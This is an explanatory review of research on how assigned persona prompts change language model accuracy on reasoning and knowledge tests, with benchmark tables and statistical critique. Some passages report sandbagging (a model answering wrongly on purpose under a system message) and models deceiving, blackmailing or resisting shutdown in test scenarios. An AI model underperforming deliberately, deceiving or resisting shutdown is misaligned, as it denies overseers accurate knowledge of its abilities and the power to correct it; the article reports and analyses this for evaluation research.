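# How assigned persona prompts change language model accuracy on reasoning tasks

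## What a persona prompt is and why its effect on accuracy matters

A persona prompt is an instruction that assigns a language model an identity or role, such as a mathematician, a religious person or a ten-year-old. People use these prompts to give chatbots a consistent manner, to simulate survey respondents and to try to get better answers. By June 2023, a popular Reddit guide to ChatGPT was already recommending requests that open with "Act as a" and a role (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025, *Principled Personas*). Researchers have since measured how personas affect accuracy on tests of reasoning and knowledge, with conflicting results. Some personas raise scores, many leave them unchanged, and a few lower them sharply. These measurements also bear on the more general question of whether a model playing a character can still use all of its abilities.

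### One question, three prompts

Take a small word problem and put it to a model in three versions.

| Version | Text the model receives |
|---|---|
| Plain | A baker packs 84 rolls into bags of six, keeps two bags and sells the rest at $4 a bag. How much money does she take? |
| Expert persona | You are an expert in math. A baker packs 84 rolls into bags of six, keeps two bags and sells the rest at $4 a bag. How much money does she take? |
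| Low-ability persona | You are a ten-year-old who struggles with arithmetic. A baker packs 84 rolls into bags of six, keeps two bags and sells the rest at $4 a bag. How much money does she take? |

The right answer is $48 whatever the persona, but what counts as a good reply can vary. A struggling child might well forget the two bags and say $56. A reader who wanted a convincing child would be happy with that, but a scoring script would mark it wrong. Luz de Araujo and colleagues therefore set a different expectation for each sort of persona. An expert in the subject should do no worse than the model with no persona, irrelevant details such as a name or favourite colour should make no difference, and scores should rise with the level of education in the description. By that standard, a fall in accuracy that would be a fault when the persona is a mathematician can be faithful role-play when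 it is a child.

An expert persona, such as a mathematician or a lawyer, is described as skilled in a field. A low-ability persona has a description that implies little knowledge or poor reasoning. The effect of a demographic persona is harder to predict because it specifies an attribute such as race, gender, religion, disability or politics, but no skill level. Any change in accuracy therefore has to come from something the model associates with the group, or from the wording. The survey *Personalization of Large Language Models* (2024) sorts personas differently, separating demographic personas from well-known real or fictional characters and from personas that developers build from one individual's data. For studying accuracy, though, sorting by implied skill level is more useful.

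Chat models receive their input in labelled parts, and a persona can go into more than one of them. The system message comes first and holds standing instructions, usually from whoever runs the product, while the user message holds what a person types. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, studied personas in system messages and noted that ChatGPT's default system message includes the sentence "You are a helpful assistant". According to *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), the effect of an expert persona depends on its placement as well as on the model and the task, so two teams that put the same sentence in different messages may get different results.

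"You are talking to a lawyer" looks similar but describes the user. Zheng and colleagues tested that wording as a separate condition. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) divides the literature the same way, into role-playing, where the persona describes the model, and personalization, where it describes the user.

### The tests, and the working a model writes

The same few tests recur across this research. GSM8K is a collection of grade-school word problems like the baker's, with 1,319 questions in its test set. AQuA consists of algebra word problems with five answer options. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in subjects from the natural sciences to law, with four options per question. GPQA contains graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of varied reasoning tasks, one of which is to keep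 track of objects while people swap them. Every question has a known right answer, so researchers don't have to judge the quality of the replies. They still have to extract the answer from each reply, usually with a script, and that step can introduce its own errors.

A model's accuracy on reasoning questions depends heavily on whether it writes out its steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each from a single pass through the network. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) cites theoretical work showing that one pass is too little for many problems whose steps depend on each other. Writing out the steps gives the model more passes and lets it build on intermediate results. Developers have since trained reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, to do this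 at length, and the same paper cites an experiment in which a larger allowance of these tokens raised scores on difficult mathematics and science. A persona might therefore lower accuracy by shortening the chain of thought, for example if a model writing in the voice of a child writes out fewer steps.

### Measuring the effect

Any claim that a persona helped or hurt needs a baseline: the same model's score on the same questions without the persona. If M(p, T) is the share of right answers on test T under persona p, and M(∅, T) is the share with no persona, the effect is

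M(p, T) − M(∅, T).

The model has to be the same because persona effects generalize poorly across models. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 persona attributes on seven pairs of small open models and concluded that persona effects "can be predictable without being portable".

An empty prompt is one sensible baseline for measuring a persona's effect, but there are others. Models react to wording, so part of any persona's effect may come simply from adding a sentence. To account for this, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, added a control group of 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". If scores varied by more than two points across the paraphrases, a one-point change under a persona would be weak evidence that the persona itself had an effect. In their data, scores did vary more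 across personas than across paraphrases, for every model and dataset. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) treats the default assistant as one more character that the model plays, so on this view even an empty prompt involves a persona.

Researchers report the size of an effect either in percentage points or as a relative change, and the two are easy to confuse. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* reports an overall MMLU score of 71.6% without a persona and 68.0% with an expert one, which is a fall of 3.6 percentage points or a relative drop of about 5%. The two figures differ more when the baseline is lower, and the relative one makes the effect look larger. For example, a fall from 60% to 39% is 21 points and a relative drop of 35%. If the test has four options per question, blind guessing scores 25% on average, so the same fall removes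 21 of the model's 35 points above chance.

Telling whether a small fall in accuracy is real requires comparing answers question by question. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right at baseline and 670 of the same questions right under a persona, with 40 answers going from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. The uncertainty comes only from the 50 answers that changed, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 points, and the three-point fall is more than four times that. If the two scores came from unrelated samples of questions, the standard error would be about 2.1 points, and the fall could easily be luck. The paired count also shows that the persona helped on ten questions, which the averages hide.

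*A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) uses paired t-tests to compare whole accuracy scores with and without a persona, and reports the size of the effect as a median *absolute* change in percentage points. Because a four-point gain and a four-point loss count the same, this measures how sensitive accuracy is to personas, not how much they harm it.

### A low score and a missing ability

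A model's score measures its performance, which is what it did under one prompt. Its competence is what it can do under the best conditions known. The distinction goes back to Noam Chomsky's linguistics in the 1960s and is usually explained in terms of inner knowledge, an awkward concept to apply to machines. Millière and Rathkopf avoid that concept by defining performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Performance can be better than competence would predict, as when a student cheats, or worse, as when a well-prepared student panics. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the distinction to model tests, arguing that a single success or failure is not enough to establish whether a model has a capacity.

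The way a model is tested can change how well it scores. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment by Hu and Frank that used two methods to test whether a model tracks subject-verb agreement. One was to show the model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask for the number of the better sentence. The other was to compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences, without asking it a question. The direct comparison often gave better results, so some of the failures came from having to make an explicit judgement rather than from poor grammar.

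A model's baseline score also depends on the prompt, and like any test score, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. If an expert persona raises accuracy from 70% to 75%, the model could already reach at least 75%, and the plain prompt did not draw out all of that ability.

So a lower score under a persona leaves three readings open, and since they have very different consequences it is worth giving them names.

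In withholding, the model still has an ability available while it writes the character's lines, but the character does not show it. The model arrives at $48, or readily could, and writes $56 because a struggling child would. Marks and colleagues imagine a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have known better and wanted the character to be wrong, but an author who believed it would write the same line. This is one reason to have a baseline, which shows whether the model gets the fact right elsewhere. Something similar happens in research on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes a study whose system message told a model to answer wrongly wherever the right answer might reveal dangerous information. The model gave wrong answers to questions that it answered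 correctly under control instructions. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues see no scheming in this, since a model that simply follows instructions would do the same. The same reasoning applies to a persona that plays dumb on request.

In non-engagement, the prompt keeps the model from using its ability, so it never works out $48. The usual argument for expert personas relies on the opposite effect. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) describes the intuition that a persona gives the task a context and thereby activates a more relevant part of what the model has learned. If "mathematician" can activate the relevant part, "child" can presumably leave it inactive. A more mundane cause, a shortened chain of thought, would have the same result.

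A persona prompt can also act as a disturbance, where the added text changes the answer for reasons unrelated to who the character is. The scoring script might be unable to read the format of the reply, or the extra sentence might tip a close decision between two options. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found drops of almost 30 percentage points from irrelevant persona details, such as a favourite colour, that have no bearing on mathematical skill. Millière and Rathkopf describe how interference can look inside a network. Small models trained on modular addition (sums that wrap around, as on a clock face) had already formed a general method but still got new sums wrong, because memorised answers interfered with it until further training removed them.

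One persona could do all of this on different questions. Accuracy alone cannot separate the cases, because $56 is the same wrong answer however the model reached it. To tell them apart, a researcher needs the model's written steps, traces of the right answer inside the model, or results from a control sentence that is just as odd but has no character in it.

### The role-play objection

Researchers have reported models that deceive, blackmail or resist shutdown in test scenarios. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, reply that many of those scenarios assign the model a role. They compare the model to an accomplished actor playing a gangster. The gangster's willingness to kneecap his rivals implies nothing fundamental about the actor's own desires and does not predict what the actor will do outside the play. According to this role-play objection, a character's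 bad behaviour is poor evidence about the model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises a related doubt, that a model playing a deceiver may have no intention of deceiving anyone, and Dung and Thormann (2026) describe a "zoo of positions" that treat language models as merely role-playing agents.

The objection concerns propensity, the tendency to attempt something, while accuracy tests bear on capability. How far to discount a danger because the model is playing a character depends on both. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe chatbots as role-play "all the way down", but they warn against taking much comfort from this. If an agent can send email or reach a bank account, its role-played actions have real consequences, and a user who loses money is little helped by learning that the thief was playing a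 part. But theft takes skill, so if harmful behaviour comes from a character, the danger depends on how much of the model's ability that character can use. A character that can use only a fraction of it would be less competent at theft, while one that can use all of it would be as dangerous as the model itself. Low scores under a persona are some reassurance if the cause is non-engagement, but none if the cause is withholding, because the ability was still there. If the cause is disturbance, the scores are not evidence about the character.

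## Experiments with expert and task-matched roles

The best-known evidence that a role can improve reasoning comes from *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (Kong, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which gave gpt-3.5-turbo, one of the models then behind ChatGPT, a role suited to each of twelve reasoning datasets. Accuracy rose on ten of them, in some cases by a very large amount, and barely changed on the other two, where the model already scored above 97%. Later experiments with other models and tests found much smaller gains, no effect or losses. Most of the disagreement is explained by what the model does without a role.

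### Role-play prompting on ChatGPT

Six of the datasets contain arithmetic word problems and two contain common-sense questions. The other four are small puzzles: Last Letter (join the last letters of several names), Coin Flip (say whether a coin is still heads up after several people have flipped it or left it alone), Date (work out a date) and Shuffled Objects (track objects that people swap).

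Kong and colleagues assigned roles through a short staged dialogue, rather than the usual single message with the role placed before the question. For each kind of task, they wrote a role-setting prompt, such as one telling the model that it is an excellent maths teacher and that the user is its student. They sent this to the model, sampled several replies and kept the one that seemed most immersed in the role. In the reply they kept for the maths teacher, the model promises clear explanations and proposes exploring the wonders of mathematics together. They call the chosen reply the role-feedback prompt and reuse it for every question in the dataset. Each time, the model receives the role-setting prompt, the chosen reply as if it had just written it, and then the question.

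The researchers also used roles that aren't experts. For Coin Flip, they told the model that it was a coin that always knows which way up it is.

| Dataset | Plain prompt | "Let's think step by step" | Role | Wrote steps under the plain prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 97.3 | 95.0 | 97.0 | yes |
| GSM8K | 76.0 | 79.6 | 78.2 | yes |
| AddSub | 88.6 | 86.6 | 91.1 | yes |
| AQuA | 53.5 | 53.9 | 63.8 | yes |
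| SingleEq | 98.2 | 96.9 | 98.0 | yes |
| SVAMP | 75.3 | 76.3 | 83.8 | yes |
| CommonsenseQA | 74.5 | 68.8 | 77.2 | yes |
| StrategyQA | 66.0 | 65.8 | 67.0 | yes |
| Date | 67.8 | 65.9 | 69.9 | yes |
| Last Letter | 23.8 | 53.2 | 84.2 | no |
| Coin Flip | 55.2 | 98.8 | 89.4 | no |
| Shuffled Objects | 38.7 | 73.5 | 67.7 | no |

The last three rows matter most. On those puzzles, the model answered almost immediately under the plain prompt, and the role raised accuracy by 60, 34 and 29 points, a mean of about 41. On the nine datasets where the model already wrote out its steps under the plain prompt, the mean gain was about 3 points, with two-thirds of it coming from AQuA and SVAMP.

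### The role as a trigger for written steps

Kong and colleagues conclude that a role works as an implicit trigger for chain of thought. Their comparison with "Let's think step by step", a phrase that people add to a question to get written reasoning, tests this well. If the role helps by making the model write out its steps, then this phrase, which does only that, should help on the same three puzzles and do little elsewhere. As expected, the phrase raised accuracy on the three puzzles by a mean of 36 points and lowered it on the other nine datasets by about 1.

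For example, when asked in a Last Letter question to join the last letters of "Williams Reza Ashton Lillian", the model replied "saznln" under the plain prompt. When assigned the role of a teacher, it noted the last letter of each name in turn and correctly answered "sann". The model could already do the task, so its 23.8% under the plain prompt was a poor measure of its competence. Of the three readings of a low score, this looks most like non-engagement, except that here the prompt without a persona failed to engage the ability.

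Kong and colleagues also make the stronger claim that a role can produce a more effective chain of thought than the phrase does, but the evidence for it is weaker. The role beat the phrase on nine of the twelve datasets, but the phrase did better on GSM8K, Coin Flip and Shuffled Objects, and the last two are among the puzzles where triggering step-by-step reasoning matters most. The role's higher mean on the three puzzles comes entirely from Last Letter. On the other two, the phrase gained 39 points on average, compared with 32 for the role.

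On the remaining two datasets, AQuA and SVAMP, the model wrote steps without being asked. The phrase added a point or less there, while the role added 10.3 and 8.5 points respectively. Kong and colleagues use individual examples to support the idea that the role improves the steps. In one, the model given the plain prompt added 4 feet and 3 inches and got 7 inches, but in the maths teacher role it converted the feet to inches first. Such an example shows that the role can coincide with better working, but showing that it usually does would require counting errors across many replies.

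The prompts also include guidance on the task. The Shuffled Objects prompt casts the model as a recorder who will "fully record the whole process", which is close to an instruction to write down every step. The Last Letter prompt casts it as a teacher and describes the operation that the students are learning. The same instructions without a role might produce much of the same gain.

Kong and colleagues kept the dialogue format and tested eight different roles on AQuA, which has 254 questions, and on SVAMP.

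| Role | AQuA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5 | 75.3 |
| Maths teacher | 63.8 | 83.8 |
| Mathematician | 60.2 | 82.3 |
| Police officer | 59.8 | 82.3 |
| Farmer | 59.8 | 82.2 |
| Doctor | 56.3 | 74.4 |
| Writer | 55.5 | 82.0 |
| Careless student | 51.6 | 68.7 |
| Maths beginner | 45.3 | 72.9 |

The roles ranked roughly as expected, with the teacher on top and the weak students below the baseline. But the mathematician beat the police officer by only one question on AQuA and tied with the officer on SVAMP. All four roles unrelated to mathematics beat the baseline on AQuA, by a mean of about 4 points, so a fair part of the gain came with having any role. If the word "mathematician" led the model to use mathematical knowledge that it didn't use with the plain prompt, the police officer should have done noticeably worse than the mathematician.

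Small changes of wording mattered about as much as the choice of profession. On AQuA, the model scored 57.1% when told only "you are a math teacher". Calling the teacher excellent and making the user a student raised this to 60.2%, and adding the model's own reply without its final sentence raised it to 61.4%. Including that sentence, about exploring the wonders of mathematics, raised the score to 63.8%, a gain of six questions. Kong and colleagues ran an extra check that they say rules out prompt length as the cause. However, they compared these wordings on a dataset that also supplies one of their main results, so the 63.8%, as the best of several tries, may be partly due to luck.

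Other models of the time gained less from the same prompts. Meta's Llama 2 70B Chat improved from 18.8% to 25.8% on Last Letter and by 5 points on GSM8K. Vicuna 33B improved from 2.2% to 5.2% on Last Letter and by 2 points on GSM8K.

### The same datasets with GPT-4 and Llama 3

Kim, Yang and Jung (2024), in *Persona is a Double-edged Sword*, tested GPT-4, the open model Llama 3 8B, and a later version of GPT-3.5 on the same twelve datasets. For each question, they asked the model to recommend a job suited to solving the problem, then put "You are a" and the job title into the prompt. They averaged the results of three runs.

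The role lowered Llama 3's accuracy on seven of the twelve datasets. The drops were small, although they are now commonly cited as evidence that personas do harm. The largest was 3.0 points, on Date, while the largest gain was 4.9 points, on AQuA. Llama 3's average accuracy across all twelve datasets rose by 0.3 points with the role. The role also lowered GPT-4's accuracy on four datasets and GPT-3.5's on two.

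Splitting the datasets as before makes the difference between the models much easier to understand. The figures below are separate means for the three puzzle datasets that ChatGPT answered without steps in 2023 and for the other nine.

| Model | Baseline, three puzzles | Change with role, three puzzles | Change with role, other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 version (Kong and colleagues) | 39 | +41 | +3.2 |
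| GPT-3.5, January 2024 version (Kim and colleagues) | 34 | +15 | +1.9 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version (Kim and colleagues) | 44 | +32 | +0.8 |
| Llama 3 8B (Kim and colleagues) | 76 | +0.7 | +0.2 |

Llama 3 8B scored 86.4% on Last Letter with no role, while GPT-4, a much stronger model, scored 19.8%. The gap is so large for such a simple task that it probably arose because Llama 3 wrote out its steps more often, though Kim and colleagues don't report how often each model did so. With a role, GPT-4 rose to 92.8% and Llama 3's score stayed where it was. A role that prompts a model to write out its steps doesn't help one that already does, and without that effect, a role raises or lowers accuracy by only a point or two.

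A role prompt can change many answers while barely changing average accuracy. In one comparison on AQuA, the role turned wrong answers right on 15.8% of the questions (40) and right answers wrong on 13.8% (35). The net gain of 2 points has a standard error of about 3.4, so it is almost no evidence of whether the role helped. Some of the new errors seem to come from a badly chosen role. For instance, the model cast itself as a civil engineer for a math problem set on a building site and got the answer wrong.

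Even sensible role choices can give quite different scores. When Kim and colleagues hand-picked "math teacher", "mathematician" and "math tutor" for three runs of Llama 3 on AQuA, the standard deviation of the scores was 6.1 points, compared with 2.1 when the model chose its own roles. The means were about the same. Three runs are few, but a difference of several points between near-synonyms is a reason to distrust any result that depends on a single wording.

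Kim and colleagues got a stranger result when they swapped the models that chose the roles. GPT-4 scored 74.8% on AQuA with job titles it chose itself and 53.5% with titles chosen by Llama 3. They infer that a model does best when it picks its own role. But GPT-4's lower score is almost the same as the 53.2% that Llama 3 got with those titles, and I would want to see the result repeated before believing that a job title can lower GPT-4's accuracy by 21 points.

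### Why the best role looks so good in hindsight

Zheng and colleagues tested 162 roles on 2,410 MMLU questions, using open models from four families. The roles were 112 occupations and 50 relationships, such as friend or mother. No role did significantly better than the prompt without one. Most had no significant effect on most models, and some lowered accuracy. Roles from the same field as the question did slightly better than others, but the similarity between role and question explained little of the variation in accuracy.

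Yet when Zheng and colleagues took the best role for each question after the fact, accuracy rose considerably. This sounds like proof that the right expert is in there somewhere, but chance alone produces the same pattern. Suppose that ten roles each answer a question correctly 30% of the time, independently of one another. The chance that all ten are wrong is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3%, so at least one is right 97% of the time. In general, with k roles that are each right with probability p, the chance that at least one is right is

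1 − (1 − p)^k.

Answers under different roles are not independent, because the same model produces them all, but the inference still fails. A model might answer 60% of the questions correctly under any role and guess at random among four options on the rest. It would score 70% under each role. Picking the best of ten roles for every question would raise the score to almost 98%, even though no role gives the model knowledge that the others don't.

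Choosing the role before seeing the answers helps separate the effect of expertise from luck. Zheng and colleagues tried several ways of choosing roles, including training a classifier, and these often did no better than picking a role at random. If "economist" reliably helped with economics questions, a classifier should have been able to learn that.

Kim and colleagues got better results by choosing between finished answers. Their method, Jekyll & Hyde, has the model solve each question once with a role and once without, then asks it which solution is better. Since models tend to favour an answer based on its position, the method asks again with the order reversed, and repeats this process up to five times until the two verdicts agree. For GPT-4, this raised mean accuracy by 10 points over the plain prompt, with about 6 of those points coming from the Last Letter task. The gain over using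 the role alone was 1.5 points.

Two attempts and a check might be more accurate than one attempt whatever the prompts, so Kim and colleagues added a control in which the model answers several times under one prompt and the most common answer is used. On AQuA, GPT-4 scored 70.9% this way without a role and 73.2% with one, compared with 76.9% for Jekyll & Hyde, which used a similar or smaller number of calls. Combining the two prompts therefore does seem to help, but the benefit may just come from variety, since the model makes different mistakes under different prompts and can sometimes spot which solution is wrong.

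### Multiple-choice answers without reasoning

Two 2026 studies tested expert personas on MMLU without letting the model reason, which eliminates the trigger effect. Their results conflict.

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* is the source of the fall from 71.6% to 68.0% mentioned earlier, which occurred with the shortest personas, such as "You are a mathematician". Accuracy fell further, to 66.3%, with descriptions of about 150 tokens that praised the expert's rigour. The chart with these numbers does not name its model, but the baseline is close to the 71.7% that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, scores in the main results. The researchers showed the model five sample questions with answers, then counted whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it gave the highest probability as its answer.

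They suggest that a persona shifts the model toward following instructions at the expense of recalling facts. In support, they report that models with more training in following system messages lost more accuracy. With matched expert personas, Mistral 7B fell by 1.4 points and Llama 3.1 8B by 22.

The Llama result looks more like disturbance than failing recall, though. Llama's score on the social science questions dropped from 77.3% to 21.8%, which is about what a model would get by choosing the same letter every time. The persona for those questions was a general description of a helpful assistant, and the same description lowered the score by only 6 points on MMLU's miscellaneous subjects. A fall to below chance on one group of subjects suggests that the persona text disrupted the model's choice of letter.

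Zhuang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, tested four sizes of Qwen3, a later Alibaba model family, along with Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They told each model that it was an expert in the subject of the question and asked it to reply with only a letter. The questions came from MMLU and MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up version of MMLU with 30 subjects.

| Model | MMLU-Redux, plain | MMLU-Redux, expert | MMLU, plain | MMLU, expert |
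|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6 | 75.4 | 75.6 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.4 | 76.7 | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.8 | 81.0 | 82.2 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.4 | 85.2 | 84.1 | 85.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 53.9 | 52.4 | 61.1 | 61.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 45.8 | 46.7 | 58.8 | 58.9 |

Within the Qwen3 family, the gain seems to grow with size, from nothing at 4B to almost 2 points at 32B. But the 32B figures are not quite consistent. Zhuang and colleagues define the overall score as the average over subjects, and the subject scores they list for the 32B model average to a gain of only 1.1 points on MMLU-Redux and 1.0 on MMLU. Based on those averages, the 32B model gained no more on MMLU-Redux than the 14B model did. The larger models still seem to benefit more than the smallest one, but the trend is only about a point across four models.

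### The cognitive alignment hypothesis

To explain the trend, Zhuang and colleagues propose that a role helps only when the model accurately represents the expert and what that expert knows, which they call persona-related cognitive alignment. If a small model represents an anatomist poorly, assigning it that role would not help, or would even confuse it. The researchers offer three pieces of evidence, two of them from measurements inside the model.

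The first experiment varied how much the prompt tells the model about the expert. It took seven subjects in which the role had lowered Qwen3-4B's score and used fuller descriptions, listing for example the organ systems that an anatomist knows. The mean loss was 5.6 points with the simple role, 1.9 with a moderate description and 0.7 with a rich one. This fits the hypothesis, but chance could also explain it. The experiment used subjects where the simple role had done badly, and a score that is low partly by chance tends to recover under any new prompt. In fact, four of the seven (college physics, geography, philosophy and accounting) show a small gain from the simple role on the full MMLU.

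For the internal measurements, they turned to entropy, which expresses how uncertain a model is about its next token. If the model gives probability pᵢ to each possible token i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

Entropy is zero when the model is certain and highest when all tokens are equally likely. A model normally produces token probabilities only after its last layer. Zhuang and colleagues took the internal state after every layer, converted it into probabilities in the same way, and subtracted the entropy under the plain prompt from the entropy under the role. A positive difference means the role made the model less certain at that layer.

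There was almost no difference in the first 16 layers. Between layers 20 and 35, the entropy of the 4B and 8B models swung widely, while the 14B model's entropy stayed close to its value without the role. Zhuang and colleagues interpret the swings as confusion about the persona and the stability as a sign that the larger model understands it.

That reading goes well beyond the measurement. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, and a model can be certain and wrong. A difference near zero could also mean that the role hardly affected the 14B model. The analysis leaves out the 32B model, which reportedly gained the most and so would have been the best test. Three models also provide little basis for a correlation, especially since the 8B model had large swings and a tiny gain. A stronger test would be to check whether entropy rose on the same questions where answers went from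 right to wrong under the role.

Finally, Zhuang and colleagues compare the internal states of the 8B model with and without the role on three subjects. The role shifted the states a lot, in different directions, for the subjects with the largest gain and the largest loss in accuracy, and hardly at all for a subject with no change. It is unsurprising that a role that changes the model's answers also changes its internal state, and the comparison doesn't show that either direction reflects a better understanding of the expert. They describe the evidence as consistent with their hypothesis, not as direct proof of it.

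As a remedy for bad roles, they joined the same role prompt in several languages into one long prompt, which raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Redux from 76.7% to 82.2%. Most of this gain may come from repetition, since a control that repeated the prompt only in English reached 81.9%. That gain of about 5 points was far larger than the gain from adding the role in the first place. On the full MMLU, mixing languages had a clearer advantage, with 84.7% against 81.5% for the best single language.

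### Why the results differ in sign

Written reasoning explains the largest differences. Assigning a role brought gains of 30 points or more when a puzzle required written steps that the model would otherwise have skipped. Chat models have since become much more likely to write steps unprompted, and reasoning models are trained to do so, which leaves less reasoning for a role to trigger. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* includes two small models trained on the output of DeepSeek R1. Every persona raised their scores on open-ended reasoning, coding and science questions, and a matched expert helped hardly more than a random one. The researchers think this is because the extra text prompts the models to reason more. However, the test had only ten questions per category, and another model judged the answers.

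When models answer without written reasoning, whether a persona helps or hurts depends on details that have little to do with expertise. The clearest example is Qwen2.5-7B, which appears in two of the studies. Zheng and colleagues found it insensitive to all 162 roles on their MMLU questions, while the later study found that even a five-token persona lowered its accuracy by more than 3 points. Luz de Araujo and colleagues hold that an expert persona should do no worse than no persona. Qwen2.5-7B meets that standard only in the first study. Sample size may explain part of the difference. With 2,410 questions, an unpaired difference has a standard error of about 1.3 points for a single wording, so a 3-point fall is near the limit of what Zheng and colleagues could detect. The later study used all 14,042 questions, and it also put sample questions in the prompt and scored letter probabilities.

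The effect of an expert role also depends on the task. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 1,140 open-ended questions to GPT-4o mini, with and without expert roles, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities. The accuracy grade was 4.05 both without a role and with a general expert role, and slightly lower with roles picked to fit the question. Depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to as high as 3.92, while clarity fell from 4.90 to as low as 4.51. The roles did best on requests for advice and worst on requests for an explanation. An answer with more caveats and technical terms can seem more expert without being more accurate, which may be one reason people keep recommending these prompts.

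These experiments do not show that an expert role gives a model access to knowledge it cannot otherwise use. The largest gains came from abilities that "Let's think step by step" also brought out, sometimes more fully, and the gains on MMLU are too small and too dependent on the set-up to support a stronger claim. The 2026 MMLU studies also tested only small and mid-sized open models, so they provide little evidence about whether the largest current models respond to an expert role in the same way.

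## Tests of whether the persona or something else moves the score

An expert persona gives the model a role but also adds words to the prompt. To find out which affects accuracy, researchers vary details that shouldn't matter, such as the character's name, the layout of the question or the description of the user. Accuracy often changes anyway, in some cases by more than 20 points.

### Names, colours and levels of schooling

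Luz de Araujo and colleagues turned their three expectations for personas into measures. Expertise advantage is the effect defined earlier, M(p, T) − M(∅, T), for an expert whose field matches the task. It should not be negative. Robustness is the worst effect among a set I of personas with irrelevant details, and it should be zero:

min over p in I of [M(p, T) − M(∅, T)].

Fidelity measures whether accuracy rises with the skill in the description. It uses Kendall's τ, which compares personas two at a time. If C pairs out of n personas are in the expected order and D pairs are reversed, then

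τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Six levels of education make 15 pairs, so 12 pairs in the expected order and 3 reversed would give τ = 0.6.

The researchers tested nine open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on 27 tasks containing 21,575 questions in all. The tasks cover school and competition mathematics, logic puzzles and factual knowledge. The irrelevant details were twelve names and six favourite colours. Some expert personas stayed the same for a whole task. Gemma 2 27B wrote the others for each question at three levels of specificity, such as an expert in history, ancient history or Minoan civilization.

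Expert personas mostly met the first expectation, helping or making no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. In the worst case, the most specialized experts lowered Gemma 2 27B's accuracy on 22% of the tasks, twice as many as they improved. Averaged over all models and tasks, only the expert personas written for each question significantly improved accuracy. Those personas may help because they name the question's topic, as in "an expert in properties of the ceiling function", and not because they assign a role. A sentence that only names the topic might work just as well.

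Irrelevant details hurt accuracy more. A name or a favourite colour had a significant effect on 14% to 59% of the tasks, including the drops of almost 30 points mentioned earlier. Some of this is because the measure takes the worst result from twelve names or six colours. If each name has a 2.5% chance of causing a significant drop by luck, at least one of the twelve will do so on up to 26% of tasks. But luck can't explain effects on 59% of tasks, or drops of almost 30 points. A regression that averages over the irrelevant personas also shows a significant drop. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

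By comparison, the effects of stated skill were small. Each step up in education added 0.7 points on average, or about 3.5 points over the five steps from "uneducated" to a graduate education. Each step in specialization added 0.8 points, and each step closer to the field of the question added only 0.2. On many tasks, experts in the right field, a related field and an unrelated one performed about equally well, as did the mathematician and the police officer in the role-play experiments on ChatGPT.

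Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tried three remedies. One prompt instructed the model not to let irrelevant attributes affect the quality of its answers. Another had it answer without a persona first and then revise the answer in character, and a third combined the two. Overall, these remedies made things worse because the smaller models lost accuracy. For the two models with at least 70 billion parameters, they improved robustness without hurting performance with expert personas. However, revising a finished answer tended to weaken the link between the persona's stated skill and the model's accuracy, probably because the model stayed close to its first answer even when the character should have done worse.

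### One persona in 48 settings

The same persona can give different results if the rest of the prompt changes. Guerra-Solano and Li (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, measured this with 41 personas, counting "a human" and no persona, on about 5,000 multiple-choice questions. They combined four ways of wording the persona, four ways of presenting the question and three temperatures (which set how randomly a model picks each token). All 48 combinations resemble settings that earlier studies used.

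They define three kinds of instability. Accuracy instability is the average gap in accuracy between two settings for the same persona. Outcome instability measures how much a persona's rank among the others changes, with more weight given to changes when the personas' scores are far apart. Question instability is the share of the questions a persona gets right in at least one setting that it doesn't get right in every setting.

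| Model | Mean accuracy (%) | Accuracy instability (points) | Outcome instability | Question instability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35.1 | 3.7 | 18.8 | 99.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.3 | 3.0 | 5.8 | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43.7 | 6.6 | 14.3 | 98.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.8 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 57.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 73.7 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 52.8 |

The 7B Qwen model's accuracy differed by about a point between settings, but the questions it got right changed considerably. Of the questions it answered correctly at least once, it got 58% wrong in some other setting.

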